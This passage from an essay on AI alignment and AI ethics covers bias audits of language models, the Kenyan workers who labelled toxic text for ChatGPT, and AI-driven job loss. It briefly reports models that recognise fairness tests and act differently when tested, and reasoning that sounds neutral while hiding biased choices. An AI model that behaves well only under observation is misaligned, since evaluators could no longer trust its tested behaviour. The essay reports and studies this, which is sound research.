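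With alignment training, the model's agreement with the direct statements fell from 49.6% to 8.1%, but its share of biased matches in the indirect test rose from 64.1% to 91.4% (random matching would give 50%). Sun and her colleagues found signs that the aligned model had interpreted "black" and "white" as colours, and they think its safeguards were therefore not triggered. *Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) reports a milder version of this pattern in two smaller Llama models, where open bias declined as alignment training went on while indirect bias stayed about the same.

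These results are weaker evidence of discrimination than they look, because a model that links the colour black with guilt won't necessarily reject a Black applicant. Recruiters' software is given applicants' names, and when Sun and her colleagues replaced the colours with names such as DeShawn and Jake, the share of biased matches fell to 38.5%, which is below chance.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested models under conditions closer to real hiring. In simple tests, models instructed not to discriminate showed little bias. Karvonen and Marks kept the instructions but added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture, or a rule to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12%, always in favour of Black or female candidates.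 The justifications in the models' written reasoning sounded neutral, so a recruiter who read them wouldn't have noticed the bias.

Their remedy came from interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, which is a large part of alignment research. A model turns text into long lists of numbers called activations. Karvonen and Marks averaged the activations for examples about White people and for similar examples about Black people, and used the difference to find a direction *u* that tracks race. They then moved every new activation *v* to the midpoint *b* between the two groups along that direction:

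v′ = v + (b − v·u)u

Suppose the average is 6 for White candidates and 2 for Black candidates. The midpoint is 4, so a résumé that scores 5 and one that scores 3 both move to 4, and the model can no longer use that difference. They did the same for gender. The remaining bias was usually below 1% and never above 2.5%, and most of the models lost little general ability.

Sun and her colleagues did the opposite, reducing bias in their word test by making a model more aware of race. Each method could be right for its own task, but a developer who checked for only one kind of bias could make the other kind worse.

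Marks works at Anthropic, and he and Karvonen found bias in several models, including Claude. This counts against the charge that company researchers keep quiet about bias in their own companies' models. But a fault is easier to publish when several rivals' models share it, especially if the researchers can also offer a remedy.

The most recent of these audits tested whether models behave better when it is obvious that they are being tested. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and emergency medicine to five models, including Claude Sonnet 5. In the obvious version of the test, a model ranked four copies of the same application under names that suggested different races. In the disguised version, the applications varied in quality, and the researchers rotated the names so that each race appeared equally often at each level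 of quality.

When asked afterwards what the obvious request was for, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time, compared with 2% for the disguised request. They ranked all four copies equally every time, but they also did so when the only difference was a hobby or a neighbourhood. An equal ranking in an obvious test is therefore weak evidence of how a model chooses between real applicants.

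The disguised test is more informative, and it found no reliable racial gap either. None of the 36 planned comparisons showed a significant difference after correction for multiple comparisons. Being listed first moved a candidate up by 0.11 places, at least as much as any racial effect in the rankings. These results suggest that current models don't have a large bias against Black names that appears only when the test is disguised. But Vohra and Ravikiran can't rule out small gaps, particularly in lending and medicine, and their prompts lacked the company details that brought out bias in Karvonen and Marks's test. An audit that combined disguise with realistic job postings would be more convincing than either test.

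Tests that are harder for models to recognise would help both fields. Safety researchers have their own reasons to worry about models that recognise tests, since a dangerous model might behave well only while it is being watched. In its card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model mentions the possibility of a test much more often than earlier models do, with only modest effects on its behaviour so far.

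### The workers who made ChatGPT less toxic

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the alignment method that also made chatbots easier to sell, can teach a model to refuse harmful requests. When human raters compare an answer that explains how to hurt someone with one that declines to, they choose the refusal, and training makes such refusals more likely. The raters have to read the harmful answer to make this comparison.

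OpenAI also wanted a filter that would detect toxic text in ChatGPT's answers and in the data for future models. To build it, OpenAI needed people to label examples of violence, hate speech and sexual abuse. From November 2021, it sent tens of thousands of passages to Sama, an outsourcing firm whose workers in Kenya did the labelling. Perrigo (2023) described their work in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, a TIME investigation based on interviews with four of the workers and hundreds of pages of internal documents, including payslips.

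About three dozen people worked on the project. They and the companies disagree about several of the conditions:

| | Workers and documents | Companies' reply |
|---|---|---|
| Pay after tax | About $1.32 to $2 an hour | Sama: $1.46 to $3.74 |
| Passages in a nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 | Sama: 70 |
| Counselling | Rare and unhelpful, with one worker repeatedly refused individual sessions | Sama: individual and group sessions available at any time |
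| Responsibility | OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour | OpenAI: Sama managed pay and mental health care, and OpenAI set no productivity targets |

A worker who read 250 passages in a shift had just over two minutes for each, and some were over 1,000 words long. The passages included graphic descriptions of child sexual abuse, murder and torture. All four workers said the job had mentally scarred them. One called the work "torture" and had recurring visions of a scene he had read.

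Sama said that the $12.50 hourly rate also covered its buildings, managers and other costs. Even so, doubling the workers' take-home pay would have added only 11% to 16% to that rate, or at most about $32,000 on contracts worth $200,000, before extra tax. When Perrigo's article appeared, OpenAI was reportedly seeking investment at a valuation of $29 billion.

Sama ended the work in early 2022, eight months early. It said OpenAI had asked it to collect images in some illegal categories. OpenAI blamed a miscommunication and said it had never wanted images of child abuse. Four Sama employees said managers gave them a different reason, bad publicity from an earlier TIME article about Sama's work for Facebook. Most of the labellers moved to lower-paid work and others lost their jobs. One worker recalled that when managers said they wanted to protect staff from such material, the staff answered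 that the job was how they provided for their families. Refusing to use such workers therefore doesn't necessarily help them unless somebody offers them better work.

### Pay, lawsuits and unions since 2023

According to CJR, a journalism review, Perrigo's article about Facebook led to a lawsuit against the company in Kenya and to workers voting to form a union. In July 2023, former Sama workers who had labelled text for ChatGPT petitioned Kenya's parliament to investigate the industry. In September 2024, an appeals court ruled that Meta, Facebook's owner, could face trial in Kenya. The workers, a reporter and the courts, not alignment researchers, brought about these changes.

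It is harder to say whether pay has improved. Sama left content moderation and text labelling in March 2023, so other firms now do that work. Anthropic's 2026 card has one paragraph on its crowd workers, who compare answers, test safety and try to make models misbehave. Anthropic says it uses only platforms that share its belief in "fair and ethical compensation", and that its contracts set standards for the workers' wellbeing. The paragraph gives no wage, country or number of workers, so nobody can use it to check these claims.

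Alignment research might also reduce the need for people to judge harmful text. In December 2022, Anthropic published a method called constitutional AI, in which a model does much of this judging by comparing answers against written principles. That would spare workers from reading some of the text, but would also remove jobs that some of them want.

### Job loss

AI may also harm workers outside data labelling, by replacing them. In August 2026 the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found no widespread displacement, but reported that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Other researchers attribute part of the fall to remote work. Many office jobs that AI can do are also jobs people can do from home, so the two causes are hard to separate.

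Some people in the safety movement have taken up the issue of job loss. Dario Amodei warned in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, and his company, Anthropic, publishes data on how people use Claude at work. FLI worked with trade unions on its 2026 declaration. Job loss fits the movement's existing fears better than data labelling does, because a system that could replace most workers would be close to the kind of system the movement wants to control.

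Coefficient Giving's reported total for AI spending doesn't show how much went to research on jobs or support for workers. Amodei's warning about job losses, like a warning about extinction, also gives employers an idea of how capable his product may become. A union can use the warning in negotiations, but it still needs someone to pay for retraining or to support people who can't find work.

### Who is best placed to help

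Safety researchers seldom deny that bias and low pay are real. Their best defence is that other people are better placed to deal with them. Courts, unions and reporters already know how to use discrimination and labour law, and New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. An alignment researcher has no special skill in any of this, and relatively few people can do her job. Many effective altruists would add that money should go to data workers only if it does more good there than it would if spent on malaria nets or on preventing a catastrophe.

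Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe this arrangement as "you handle fairness, we handle alignment". They think it can help build coalitions, but that problems belonging to both fields can be overlooked by both. For example, in their own lists, learning from human feedback appears among the methods of AI safety and the abuse of crowd workers among the risks that AI ethics studies, although these are parts of the same activity. Labour conditions feature much more in the ethics papers.

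Critics answer that people with access to the companies are best placed to help. This is only partly true of measuring bias, since Gao and his colleagues tested 14 models through services open to paying customers and did not need any developer's goodwill to publish an unflattering result. But Karvonen and Marks's method for repairing a model requires control over its activations. The developer of a commercial model normally keeps that control to itself, so only its own staff could add the method to the product.

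The critics are most convincing about data workers. When TIME investigated, OpenAI didn't disclose which outsourcing firms it used, and TIME's reporter, Perrigo, needed leaked payslips and workers willing to risk their livelihoods. A researcher inside the company can ask which firm supplies her ratings and what it pays the raters. She may also decide how much disturbing text they see and how quickly they must work. The raters do part of her research, so she can't easily leave their working conditions to another field.

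Access doesn't guarantee influence. OpenAI's superalignment team couldn't get the computing power the company had publicly promised it, and a researcher who asks the purchasing department about raters' wages may have no more success. But a minimum wage for raters would cost far less than a fifth of OpenAI's chips. The researcher could ask for one in the next contract, along with a limit on raters' daily exposure to disturbing content and permission to publish both terms.
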